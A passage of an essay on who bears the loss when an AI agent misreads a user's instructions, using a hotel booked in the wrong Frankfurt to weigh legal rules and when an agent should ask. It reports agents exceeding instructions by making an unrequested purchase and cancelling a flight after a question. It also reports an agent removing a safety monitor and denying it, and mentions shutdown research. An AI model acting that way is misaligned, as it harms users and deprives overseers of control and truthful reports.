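The provider's advantage depends on users reading the screen. If the user values his time at €20 an hour, spending a minute and a half on a long summary costs him 50 cents, while a five-second glance at an address costs about 3 cents. But users who see the screen for every purchase may stop reading it. If it catches only 80 per cent of the misreadings, it costs 5 cents and lets through 60 cents' worth of errors, so either of the other precautions would be better. Even without counting the user's time, the screen has to catch about 92 per cent of misreadings to be better than the hotel's question.

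That comparison makes the hotel's question look more effective than it is, because the question works only if a human answers it. The agent that chose Frankfurt (Oder) would probably confirm that choice.

Some errors are cheapest for the user to prevent. If he types May when he means March, a full address doesn't help, and the provider would have to question the dates of every trip to catch the mistake. He could reread his sentence in four seconds, which is worth about 2 cents of his time.

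The hotel is better placed to catch the mistake when something on the form looks wrong. Suppose one booking in 1,000 comes from a private guest who orders 60 rooms. A hotel that questions only those guests spends 30 cents per 1,000 bookings, and it can still question them after every earlier precaution has failed.

Better agents would also change the answer. Once they misread fewer than one booking in 300, the user's check costs more than it saves. The hotel's question stops being worthwhile at one in 500, and the provider's screen at one in 3,000. Below that last rate, it is cheaper to accept the errors and pay for them than to take any of these precautions. Accepting errors is already cheaper for very small purchases. If a wrong sandwich costs €2 and agents get 2 per cent of sandwiches wrong, the expected loss is 4 cents per sandwich, which does not justify a 5-cent precaution.

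So the cheapest avoider varies with the error, and a rule that always picks the same party will sometimes pick the wrong one. But having a judge calculate costs for every €380 booking would be worse. In practice, the choice is among simple rules that each have a few exceptions.

### Holding the user to the booking

The simplest rule binds the user to everything the agent agreed to. Rasmusen supports it as the general rule for human agents, because the principal chooses the agent, pays him, instructs him and can check his work. The principal also knows that any agent will make some mistakes, so in a sense he intends some wrong orders when he hires one. In *Butler v. Maples* (1869), a case Rasmusen discusses, a buyer's agent paid 40 cents a pound for cotton, although his instructions set an average price of 30 cents and told him not to take ownership before delivery in Memphis. Most of the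 cotton burned before it reached a boat. The United States Supreme Court made the buyer pay, since the seller could not practically have asked about secret instructions. The hotel likewise did not know that the user's instructions included the words "for the trade fair".

Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want a similar default for AI in European contract law, possibly as a set of rules that parties could choose to adopt. It has four main parts:

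- An agent's declarations belong to the principal who deploys it, except where the counterparty acts in bad faith or the agent has evidently exceeded its authority.
- Private limits on the agent's authority do not affect a counterparty who neither knew nor should have known of them. German company law already treats a managing director's internal limits this way.
- A statutory list names transactions that no agent may conclude, or only with extra safeguards. It could include sales of core assets, changes to a company's structure and commitments above a threshold such as €1 million.
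- Principals choose among standard grades of authority, which a "traffic light" shows to people and machine-readable data show to other agents.

The list is a good idea because it limits the damage from the worst errors while barely hindering ordinary trade. The traffic light would help with limits that fit a standard grade. For instance, if the hotel had known that the agent had no authority to buy non-refundable rooms, the agent could not have made the Frankfurt booking. But a light that permits hotel bookings up to €400 would be green for either Frankfurt, so the hotel would keep its €380.

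Hacker and Holweg also apply the traffic light to Air Canada's chatbot. They argue that if the chatbot had signalled that it could give information and sell ordinary tickets but not grant rebates, any declaration it made about rebates would have been void. This is less attractive for customers, because a company could let a chatbot talk freely about discounts and use a coloured label to make whatever it said non-binding, leaving customers to bear the loss from its bad information. The tribunal's reasoning would still help the customer, since it was based on the company carelessly giving false information, not on a promise.

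Full liability also gives the user too strong an incentive to avoid misreadings. If he owes €380 for every misreading and the hotel never has to give him credit, he expects to lose €7.60 per booking, although misreadings waste only €3.00 per booking. The other €4.60 is a transfer to the hotel. He then has reason to check more than is sensible, or to give up an agent that is useful overall.

The more serious objection is that the user has few of the means of control that justified Rasmusen's rule. He can choose among agents and write clearer instructions, but he rarely knows the agents' error rates and can't offer software a bonus. Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail with agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Desai and Riedl are more optimistic. According to the Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*,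 they think the technical infrastructure between developers and AI agents already constrains the agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines human agents. If they are right, developers have most of the control, so Rasmusen's argument for making the principal pay supports making the provider pay instead.

A defender of full liability can reply that none of this is the hotel's concern, and that the user can recover the money from the provider. That is a fair answer if he can recover it. But if the provider's terms exclude the claim, the loss stays with the user, who was least able to prevent it.

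### Letting the user withdraw for a price

German law lets a user who made a qualifying mistake avoid the booking if he pays the hotel's reliance loss. If that loss averages €150 in the invented example, the user expects to pay €3.00 per booking, which equals the average loss to society from misreadings. He will therefore take precautions that are worth taking and has no reason to take more. American law uses a similar measure for estoppel, which applies when someone could easily have corrected a false impression of authority but kept silent. Rasmusen explains that the other party recovers only the loss the silence caused, not the profit it expected.

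Hotels will object that any such right invites lies. A user whose agent booked what he wanted could find a similar room for €100 less and claim that the agent misunderstood him. If the hotel lost €150 because it trusted the booking and turned away another guest, he must pay that €150 and ends up €50 worse off. If the hotel had empty rooms anyway, he owes nothing and gains €100. The duty to pay reliance loss deters lying when the hotel would lose most, but not in the low season.

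The best reply is that the user wrote his instruction before he had anything to regret. If he wrote "Frankfurt for the trade fair" and the agent booked a hotel in Frankfurt (Oder), his claim is credible. If he wrote "somewhere nice in Frankfurt" and complains about the hotel's character, he should stay bound by the booking. An honest user who gives a vague instruction will sometimes lose under this test, but he could have prevented that by writing a few more words.

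A subtler form of cheating is for principal and agent to collude, so that the principal honours deals that turn out well and disowns the others. The legal scholar George Cohen, whose theory Rasmusen discusses, explains much of agency law by this danger. Rasmusen finds the theory too narrow because it leaves out agents who make mistakes or run off with the money, and he doesn't believe that such cases are much rarer than collusion. A user can hardly conspire with his software after the event if the provider keeps the record. But he could write an instruction that conflicts with almost any booking, as an excuse to disown it later, so a court should read contradictory instructions against the user who wrote them.

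### Making the counterparty pay

The hotel bears the loss if the user can walk away from the contract. Rasmusen accepts this result for obvious errors, because the other party is present when the agent makes the contract and the principal is not. He imagines an agent who offers $700 for a refrigerator listed at $400, only to get it slightly sooner. The seller knows that the principal wouldn't pay an extra $300 for speed, so the principal should not have to honour the deal. If the agent offers $450, the principal should have to honour it, since an extra $50 is not obviously absurd. Preventing either overpayment would take the principal about the same effort, but the seller can easily notice only the larger one.

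He also considers an agent who orders the wrong goods while drunk. If the seller knows the agent is drunk, the seller should bear the loss. An AI agent can show signs of trouble too, for instance by ordering the same room five times in a minute, and a hotel that accepts all five orders deserves little sympathy.

A hotel that doesn't know it is dealing with an agent has less reason to be suspicious of an odd request, because the buyer might have a personal reason for it. Rasmusen makes this point about principals who stay hidden. The Frankfurt form carried only the user's name. If the agent had identified itself, the hotel would have had slightly more reason to ask about a strange order, but this one wasn't strange.

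The European Law Institute's article 22 goes further and can release a consumer even when the hotel could not have noticed the error. If the hotel spread the loss over its guests, each booking in the example would cost €3.00 more, or €0.30 more if every guest has to answer a question. Guests who book for themselves would then pay for errors made by other people's agents. Hotels might also refuse agents, as United Airlines has done, which would protect hotels from the errors but deprive careful users of a useful service. The counterparty should bear the loss only when it caused the error or could have noticed it.

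### What the provider could owe

The provider is the cheapest avoider in the basic example and in many of the more realistic variations. It designs the payment screen, sees thousands of bookings and can correct a confusion between two towns for all its users at once. Error rates are hard to observe before something goes wrong, so users may not know to buy the agent that shows the address. Making the provider pay for the loss gives it a reason to prevent these errors without requiring users to become experts.

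Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's analysis of American law, which covers agency, product liability, negligence and contract. In a discrimination case against the software company Workday, a court allowed claims to proceed on the theory that the company's screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers who used it, so the vendor could be directly liable. That case concerned job applicants, and it doesn't show that a provider owes a user €380. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who built, changed or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by blaming the system, but the law does not divide the loss between provider and user.

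A contract claim is the most natural route, since the user and the provider already have a contract. Under the European Union's 2019 directive on digital content and services, a service must be fit for its usual purposes and perform as consumers can reasonably expect. If it doesn't, the consumer can demand that the provider fix it and, if that fails, can get a price reduction or end the contract. A partial refund of a €20 subscription would cover little of a €380 mistake, so the claim for damages matters most, and the directive leaves damages to national law.

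A provider could also argue that its service met the normal standard, for example if its agent misreads 2 per cent of bookings and so does every other agent on the market. This defence has some force against a claim over a single wrong booking, but less against a claim that the agent was badly designed. An agent that spends €380 on a non-refundable room without first showing the user which town it is in lacks a cheap safeguard, whatever its average performance. Frankfurt Kurnit expects the standard to rise, and warns that what counts as reasonable care today may be seen as negligence once industry practice has settled.

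Product liability generally would not compensate a user for money spent on an unwanted room. The European Union's new directive expressly treats software as a product and does not require proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not this kind of financial loss. American courts also generally refuse to award damages in tort when a defective product causes only financial loss. The Regulatory Review describes a proposal to treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. That could make a defect easier to prove, but the user's loss would still be only financial.

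The European Law Institute's 2025 rules for consumers' digital assistants are meant to prevent errors as well as allocate the resulting losses. Article 6 requires the supplier to give consumers a chance to confirm or object to a transaction, or to let them opt out entirely. Confirmation resembles the 5-cent precaution if the request shows which town the hotel is in. A right to object gives less protection when the room is non-refundable, unless the agent waits before it pays. Article 15 requires suppliers to warn users about trading partners that the suppliers learn are problematic, which would help with fake hotels but not with an honest hotel in the wrong town.

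Article 12 deals with conflicts of interest. A provider that earns a commission from the hotel in Frankfurt (Oder) may profit from a misreading, and CERRE's paper notes that users can rarely see such an influence. The ordinary calculation assumes that the provider gains nothing from errors, but a commission gives it a reason to tolerate them. The provider should therefore have to hand over the commission as well as compensate the user.

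According to the European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025), the rules also cover suppliers' liability to third parties. A claim against the provider would matter to the hotel if the user didn't have to pay. If the user pays the hotel's reliance loss and recovers the money from the provider, the hotel doesn't need a separate claim unless the user can't pay. Having the user pay first is usually better because each party deals with someone it already knows.

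Participants at the launch of the rules discussed suppliers as the best risk avoiders. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned that some provisions might undermine innovation by imposing rigid obligations. The precaution, a screen that costs 5 cents per booking, is not a great burden, but false claims are a more serious problem. If 1 per cent of users falsely report a misreading and the provider pays €150 each time, it loses an average of €1.50 per booking, thirty times the cost of the screen. A small provider could fail because of these claims even if its agent worked well.

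This objection justifies limiting the provider's liability but not removing it. The provider should pay when the booking differs from something the user specified, such as the town, the date or the maximum price. It should not pay for the user's own mistakes or for preferences he never mentioned. Since the provider usually holds the record of the instruction, it should also lose the dispute if it can't produce that record. Otherwise it would have an incentive not to keep records.

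### Copying the card industry

Wagman wants to decide in advance who bears the loss, and gives the card industry's liability shift as a model. When the industry introduced chip cards, it made the party that had not adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. After the main US shift took effect in October 2015, a shop that could only swipe a chip card might have to bear a loss that would previously have fallen on the customer's bank. This gave shops a strong reason to replace their terminals.

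A similar rule for agents could make the provider pay if its agent booked a non-refundable room without showing the user which town it was in. The user would pay if the provider had shown the town clearly and the user had approved the booking. A hotel might bear the loss if its booking system discarded a note the agent had sent about the trade fair. The result would depend on whether each party had taken an agreed precaution, so nobody would have to find out why the model picked the wrong Frankfurt.

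The comparison has limits. It is easy to tell whether a shop has a chip terminal, but harder to tell whether an address was shown clearly enough, since it may appear at the bottom of a crowded screen. The rule also gives a provider that complies no further reason to improve its model, unless the provider bears some of the loss from the errors that remain. Finally, the card networks could impose their rule because contracts tied banks and shops to them, but no similar body connects every hotel with every provider.

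Card networks could fill part of this gap, because most agents pay by card. But PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Wagman also doubts that private standards will settle liability well, since every company involved would prefer somebody else to pay. A legislator could decide who bears the loss by default and leave the details of each precaution to the industry, which has the technical knowledge.

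### Splitting or insuring the loss

When everyone involved could have helped prevent a loss, splitting it is arguably fair. Whincop proposed in 1997 that principals and third parties should share the cost of an agent's error according to how careless each had been. Rasmusen is sceptical of simple sharing because someone who bears only part of a loss has too little reason to prevent it. He relies on Bengt Holmström's work on teams, which implies that sharing works only if the shares depend on how much care each party took, or if the law punishes everyone involved.

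The objection is weaker than it sounds for hotel rooms. If the user, the hotel and the provider each bear a third of the €3.00, the provider still saves €1.00 by spending 5 cents. But if each error costs €6, as with a wrong lunch order, the expected loss is 12 cents per order. The 5-cent precaution is then worthwhile, but the provider's share of the loss is only 4 cents, so it has no financial reason to take it. With these figures, equal sharing stops the provider from taking a worthwhile precaution whenever an error costs between €2.50 and €7.50. Whincop's version avoids this problem, but a court would have to assess how careless each of the three parties was, even for a €6 loss.

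Insurance is more useful because it spreads a loss without requiring anyone to divide the blame. With an error rate of 2 per cent, an insurer would have to charge at least €3.00 per booking. A provider that shows the address could get a much lower price. Insurers would see error rates across many providers, which individual users can't, and would charge less for the better agents. But as Wagman points out, an insurer can't price a risk until someone knows whose risk it is.

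In *Agents, Inc.* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Werbach proposes registering AI agents. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Full registration would add a surety bond, which is money or a guarantee set aside to meet claims, and a contract for resolving disputes. A bond would help a hotel that can't find the user or doubts that he can pay, but it would not determine whether the hotel deserves the money. Unless the provider funds the bond, users will pay for errors they could not prevent.

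The usual objection to insurance is that people who have it take less care. An insurer can reduce this problem by making the provider pay the first part of each loss and raising the premium after repeated errors. Insurance is most attractive for the errors that remain after simple precautions are in place, because an error that happens once in 5,000 bookings is too rare to justify a confirmation screen but can still ruin somebody's trip.

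### Businesses and consumers

Rasmusen's argument that a principal can spread the cost of testing an agent over many transactions fits a company much better than a consumer. At these rates, a company that makes 10,000 bookings a year can expect 200 misreadings and a loss of €30,000. It can afford to test several agents, set limits on them, negotiate with the provider and buy insurance. A consumer who makes five bookings a year can expect to lose €15, which is too little to justify an afternoon of testing.

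Businesses should normally be bound in full, except where an error is obvious or they have agreed otherwise with their counterparties. Hacker and Holweg's proposal suits them well, and their paper does not cover consumer law. A company that does not want the risk can pass it to the provider by contract. A very small business's knowledge of agents is closer to a consumer's, so there is a good case for giving it the same claim against the provider as a consumer.

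Consumers should be able to withdraw when the booking departs from something they had specified, but they should pay the hotel's reliance loss and recover it from the provider. In the Frankfurt case, the user would owe €150 to a hotel that turned away another guest, and the provider would reimburse him. If he had typed May instead of March, he would have to pay the €150 himself. Contracts between companies should not be able to change this result. Competition Policy International reports Frankfurt Kurnit's view that, under American law, terms agreed between a vendor and a business do not bind consumers.

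This allocation costs the hotel its profit on a booking the guest never wanted, and some honest hotels will find that unfair. But it protects them from ending up worse off for having trusted the form, and puts most of the remaining cost on the company that can do something about the problem.

### When both sides use agents

If asking why the guest is coming costs a room-selling agent 1 cent, instead of the 30 cents it costs a receptionist, the hotel's side becomes the cheapest avoider in the example. But the question reveals the error only if the user's agent passes on the words "trade fair" instead of just confirming the town. The hotel should therefore lose its claim if its agent received enough information to recognise the error, and the user's provider should pay if the user's agent withheld information that the user would have been happy to share.

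Sellers should also answer for what their own agents do. The CMA, Britain's competition authority, says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible if an AI agent it uses does something illegal. In Wagman's holiday example, the airline's agent made a counteroffer that dropped the checked bags without saying so. The airline could have prevented the loss most easily, by stating the change, and it gained from the other agent's failure to notice. Even if such a counteroffer is legal, the airline has a poor claim to keep the advantage.

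Competition Policy International notes that chains of agents from several vendors will make it harder to find out who caused an error. A consumer should be able to claim from the provider whose agent they used, without having to investigate the chain. The provider can then pursue its suppliers, since it has contracts with them and can demand their records.

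## How should an agent work out what its user means?

A provider that has to pay for its agent's misreadings will want fewer of them. Will theory is useful when the agent interprets the user's instruction. No outsider relies on that instruction, so the agent can look for the user's inner intent, as a judge does with a last will, and use everything it knows about him. Declaration theory is useful when the agent fills in a hotel's booking form. The hotel relies on the form, so a court will normally read it in its declared sense, whatever the user told the agent.

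An agent should interpret its user's words generously but be precise when it writes to others. Suppose the user calls his firm's branch in Mainz "the Frankfurt office" and asks for a room near it. An agent with access to his calendar can work out that he needs a room in Mainz. When it writes to a hotel, however, it should give the town and the street, because the hotel doesn't know what he means by "the Frankfurt office". The two traders who agreed on "Haakjöringsköd" could use the word in the wrong sense only because they both understood it the same way.

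The agent should also share less than it knows. The €400 limit helps it choose a room, but a hotel that learns the limit during a negotiation has little reason to offer a price below it.

American law on human agents has a similar asymmetry. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and apparent authority on what the third party reasonably believes.

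### What a human agent may assume

The most useful legal text on reading instructions is § 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, reprinted with examples in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025). It has three parts:

1. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. What counts is how the agent reasonably understands those words and objectives when deciding how to act.
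2. A reading of the words is reasonable if it reflects a meaning that the agent knows the principal gives them. If the agent knows of none, the standard is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read them in context, taking into account the agent's duty to the principal.
3. An understanding of the objectives is reasonable if it fits what the principal expressed and what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances that created the agency.

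Under the first part, the principal doesn't have to list every step. Someone who sends an agent to drive a package across the country has also authorised the agent to buy petrol. Under the second part, a human assistant who knows that "the Frankfurt office" means the one in Mainz should book in Mainz.

Open Casebook illustrates the limits of an agent's authority with a man who hires an agent to buy first editions of gaming books. The agent may sign a purchase agreement. But if the seller bullied the buyer at school and slips in a clause sending any claims over the bullying to arbitration, the agent has no authority to accept that clause, because nobody would think an order for books covers it.

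Principals can still be bound by clauses they never read. In a case noted in the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018), homeowners' roofers ordered and opened packages of shingles with contract terms printed on the wrapping, and the court held the homeowners to those terms. AI agents accept terms and conditions all the time, so it matters to users which clauses bind them. A hotel guest should expect to be bound by the hotel's ordinary cancellation rules, but not by a clause unrelated to his stay.

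Desai and Riedl give an example of how much discretion § 2.02 leaves an agent. At 3 p.m. someone gives an assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m., says it is urgent, and picks up the phone. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the post office $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do so, given the urgency and the lack of directions. A principal who gives so few directions may regret the result but has to accept a reasonable choice.

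Authority can also end without a new instruction. Under § 3.09 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), it ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the organisers cancel the trade fair before the agent has booked, a human agent should stop and ask, and so should an AI agent that carries out old instructions on a schedule.

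The standard in § 2.02 is a reasonable understanding of what the user intends, which can differ from what the user actually intends. If a user types May when he means March, and nothing suggests a slip, an agent that books May has understood him reasonably. The agent should still aim at the user's actual intent, and reasonableness is the test of whether it tried hard enough. The Frankfurt agent would fail that test because the instruction mentioned the fair.

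### Implied authority and value alignment

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares implied authority with value alignment, which it describes as the idea that an AI system must act according to its users' values. A programmer can't write an objective that rules out every bad action, just as a principal can't foresee every choice an agent will face. Lawyers fill the gap with what the agent can reasonably understand the principal to want. Developers fill it by training a model on examples of good responses, then adjusting the model based on how people, or another model, judge its output.

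Riedl and Desai argue that alignment training makes models better at inferring what a request leaves out. That is plausible, and both this training and implied authority deal with incomplete instructions. But implied authority depends on the aims of one principal, while alignment training mostly teaches what people in general prefer, which developers usually sum up as being helpful, honest and harmless. An agent with all three qualities can still misjudge what a particular user wants and, for example, book a room in the wrong town.

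Human agents also have a personal reason to be careful. In another of their examples, an agent with a limit of $100 spends $150 on a courier and has to pay the extra $50 himself. A software agent doesn't pay for such mistakes, so any caution has to come from its design.

In their view, loyalty is what software most lacks. They imagine a user who wants a phonograph for under $500. His agent finds the same model at two prices and chooses the higher one, either because the platform has told it to favour that seller or because the seller campaigns against animal cruelty, which the developer trained the agent to value. The user stays within his budget and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

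Riedl and Desai want developers to add loyalty to their training goals. They are right, because an agent could understand an instruction perfectly and still serve somebody else's interests. They also expect that a card issuer can often undo a wrong purchase if the user thinks the agent exceeded its authority. But the issuer is likely to treat the purchase as authorised, so the agent should make sure it understands the user before it buys anything.

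### Weighing the possible meanings

Choosing a reading is an inference from evidence, and probability theory has a standard form for it:

P(intent | words, context) ∝ P(words | intent, context) × P(intent | context)

The bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The left side is the probability that the user wants a particular thing, given his words and what else the agent knows. It depends on how likely someone who wants that thing is to use those words, and on how likely this user was to want it before he wrote anything.

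Suppose, using invented numbers, that 98 per cent of people who want a room in either Frankfurt want the one on the Main, and 90 per cent of them just write "Frankfurt". The other 2 per cent want the town on the Oder, and because they are used to the confusion, only 20 per cent of them leave out the river. The share of all these people who just write "Frankfurt" is then 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882 for Frankfurt am Main and 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 for Frankfurt (Oder). Dividing each by their sum gives a 99.5 per cent chance that a user who just writes "Frankfurt" means the one on the Main and a 0.5 per cent chance that they mean the one on the Oder, before the agent takes the trade fair into account.

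What a user leaves out is also evidence of what he means. A person who wants to cancel a flight usually writes "cancel". Suppose a traveller's earlier messages suggest a 30 per cent chance that he wants to cancel. Suppose also that 20 per cent of people who want to cancel ask about the terms first, while 90 per cent of people who only want information ask about them. If the traveller asks about the terms, the chance that he wants to cancel falls to about 9 per cent. Instinct's agent, which reportedly cancelled a flight after such a question, had no good reason to do so.

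The same formula helps explain why the user's agent and the hotel can reasonably understand him differently. The agent's context includes his calendar and earlier conversations, while the hotel has only the form and the customs of its trade. Declared intent is roughly what the formula gives when applied with the recipient's context. But courts also consider whether someone can fairly be held responsible for how his words came across, which isn't a matter of probability.

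A language model normally produces a reading without calculating any of this, so the formula is mainly a standard for judging the result. It also doesn't determine which reading the agent should act on, because the most likely one isn't always the best choice.

The €400 could be a limit per night or for both nights. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the user meant a nightly limit. It can book a good hotel for €700 in total or a plainer one for €380. If he meant €400 altogether, the good hotel would put him €300 over his limit. If he meant €400 a night, he would lose some comfort in the plainer hotel, worth perhaps €60 to him.

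| | Meant per night (70%) | Meant in total (30%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the €700 hotel | €0 | €300 | €90 |
| Book the €380 hotel | €60 | €0 | €42 |

The agent should book the plain hotel, even though the user is less likely to have meant that, because a mistake in that direction does much less harm. A human assistant who isn't sure about the budget may pick the cheaper option for the same reason.

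### When to ask

An expected loss of €42 is still worth avoiding if a short message could remove it. Let p be the agent's confidence in its reading, L the loss if the reading is wrong, and c the cost of asking a question that settles what the user meant. The agent should ask when (1 − p)L is greater than c.

| Situation | p | L | (1 − p)L | c | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable room | 0.90 | €380 | €38 | €5 | Yes |
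| Room with free cancellation | 0.90 | €10 | €1 | €5 | No |
| Non-refundable room, after the agent has looked up the venue | 0.99 | €380 | €3.80 | €5 | No |

In the second row, the loss is only the trouble of cancelling and booking again. The third row shows why an agent should look things up before it asks. A web search takes almost no effort and doesn't interrupt anyone, so the rule should apply only to doubts that remain after searching. For a non-refundable room at €380, the agent can skip the question only if it is more than 98.7 per cent sure.

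Most of the five-euro cost of asking a question comes from waiting for the answer. The user needs only a few seconds to read and answer it, but may be in a meeting for three hours, and during a trade fair the room may be gone by then. The cost therefore varies with the hour and the market.

If the agent can't reach the user, it may still be able to reduce the cost of a mistake. Suppose the same hotel sells a refundable room for €20 more. Paying the extra €20 is better than an expected loss of €38, though worse than asking the user at a cost of €5.

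An agent can go wrong by applying the rule to one detail at a time. Suppose it is 97 per cent sure about each of five independent details of a trip, and each error would cost €100. The expected loss on each detail is €3, which doesn't justify a €5 question. But there is a 14 per cent chance that at least one detail is wrong, and the expected loss across all five is €15, so a single message asking about all of them is worth sending.

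L should include other people's losses. A German user who can avoid the booking may owe the hotel only €150, or nothing if the hotel had empty rooms. An agent that counted only its user's loss would then ask less often and leave hotels with more unwanted bookings.

In AI research, this way of thinking goes back to assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In these games, a human and a robot share a score that measures how well the outcome satisfies the human's preferences. Only the human knows these preferences, so the robot has to learn them from what the human does. The robot's best strategy can therefore include watching first, or acting to draw out information, even if no one programmed a rule to do so.

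*The Off-Switch Game*, by the same researchers, shows that a robot that is unsure what a person wants can have a reason to let that person switch it off, and that this reason disappears as the robot becomes certain. Real users are less helpful than the human in these games. Many type one line and leave, so an agent gets little evidence of what they want unless it asks.

### What experiments have found

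Language models don't reliably notice when a request is missing information. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) tested agents on real software bugs, giving them the full bug report, a version with much of the detail removed, or that shortened version plus a simulated user who could answer questions. Asking questions improved results by up to 74 per cent over the shortened report alone. But the models had trouble telling complete reports from incomplete ones, and seldom asked unless their instructions encouraged them to.

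Users often supply details one at a time, which causes a different problem. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several messages. They ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. On average, the models performed 39 per cent worse than with the full instruction. Most of the drop disappeared when the models received all the pieces in one message, so the wording of the pieces was not the main cause. The models tended to guess a complete answer early and keep it as new facts came in. An agent that settles on Frankfurt (Oder) at the start may keep that town even after the user mentions his train to Frankfurt am Main.

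Shopping agents can follow an instruction and still miss its purpose. Bansal and colleagues (2025) built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants and tradespeople and dealt with the businesses' own agents. Models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer, although a customer who asks for a good restaurant surely doesn't mean the one that replies fastest.

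Agents also exceed clear instructions, as they did in the phone-buying study when they went over the user's budget. In February 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including taxes and fees, though he had not asked it to buy anything. That was the more basic error, but Riedl and Desai discuss the purchase as a puzzle about how much an agent should pay for a staple food during a bird flu outbreak.

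Even an agent that has been told the goal may be talked out of pursuing it. Desai and Riedl mention a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop with the goal of making a profit. Claude turned down an offer at a markup of 567 per cent, stocked up on tungsten cubes for a fridge meant for food and drink, and sold at a loss when people persuaded it to. It had plenty of information about what the shop's owner wanted, but it complied too readily with whoever was writing to it.

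All these tests used models from 2024 or 2025, which are several generations old, and most used software to simulate the user. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often agents in late 2026 make the same mistakes. The mistakes are still worth testing for, especially guessing early and treating a question as an order. The reported flight cancellation suggests that current products may still treat questions as orders.

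Greater ability won't necessarily stop agents from exceeding their instructions. Constantin (2026) mentions in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A vague request is unlikely to explain this behavior.

### Agents that are wrongly sure

The asking rule needs an accurate p. An agent that is 99 per cent confident but right only 90 per cent of the time calculates an expected loss of €3.80 on the Frankfurt room and doesn't ask. The true expected loss is €38, so the overconfident agent skips a question that would have helped.

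Training can make this worse. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) shows that the model's confidence in its answers to a set of exam questions matched its accuracy closely before the final stages of training and noticeably less closely afterwards. The model is old, and answering exam questions is different from booking hotels, but the result shows that a more helpful model isn't always better at estimating how likely it is to be right.

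One remedy is to have the model interpret the instruction ten times and check whether the interpretations agree. This catches ambiguous instructions, but it doesn't help if the agent relies on the same misleading web page every time and so always picks Frankfurt (Oder).

Providers have better information in their own records. If users correct 10 per cent of the bookings for which the agent reported 99 per cent confidence, the provider can treat 99 per cent as 90 from then on. This adjustment will still be a little too small, because users don't report errors they never notice. A provider should also set a few fixed rules that apply regardless of the agent's confidence. For example, it could require the agent to ask the user before any non-refundable purchase above a certain amount, since a mistaken p does the most damage there.

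### Too many questions

An agent that asks its user about every detail can be as useless as a reckless one. A user who has to choose the town, floor, bed and breakfast could have booked the room himself. Wagman's complaint about agents that need approval for every purchase applies here too.

The formula counts the user's time but leaves out the effect of earlier questions. Users stop reading questions that come often, just as they stop reading approval screens. A tenth question in one day may take only two seconds to answer, but it prevents almost no errors. An agent should therefore save its questions for doubts that could lead to serious mistakes, even when the formula would justify asking about smaller doubts.

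Good questions are also specific. A user can easily say yes to "Is this correct?" without thinking, which is much harder to do with "The fair is in Frankfurt am Main, but this hotel is in Frankfurt (Oder). Which town do you want?" A question with only an 80 per cent chance of revealing the error prevents 80 per cent as much expected loss, which for the non-refundable room is €30.40 instead of €38.

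Memory can further reduce the number of questions an agent needs to ask. If it has asked once whether the user's budgets are per night, it needn't ask again next month. But habits are weaker evidence than they seem, because a man who always books the cheapest room for himself may want something better when he takes his mother along. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's current guidance, a model should adapt to what it knows of a user without generalising too far or overriding the details of the request.

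### When the agent thinks it knows better

The most worrying objection is that an agent told to look for inner intent may disregard what the user says. If the user's words are only evidence, enough other evidence can outweigh them. An agent might spend €450 despite a €400 limit because it has inferred that the user cares more about the fair than the money. A provider could defend almost any purchase this way.

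OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. The *Model Spec* (2025) illustrates a misread instruction with an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." The version of 29 October 2026 has five core values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI regards faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models which take more consequential actions must do more than interpret specific instructions.

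Under the new Spec, a person's instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what they value. This is close to § 2.02, and closer to Savigny's view than one might expect, although he trusted words less. "Ordinarily" leaves room for other evidence, but an agent needs a good reason to depart from plain words.

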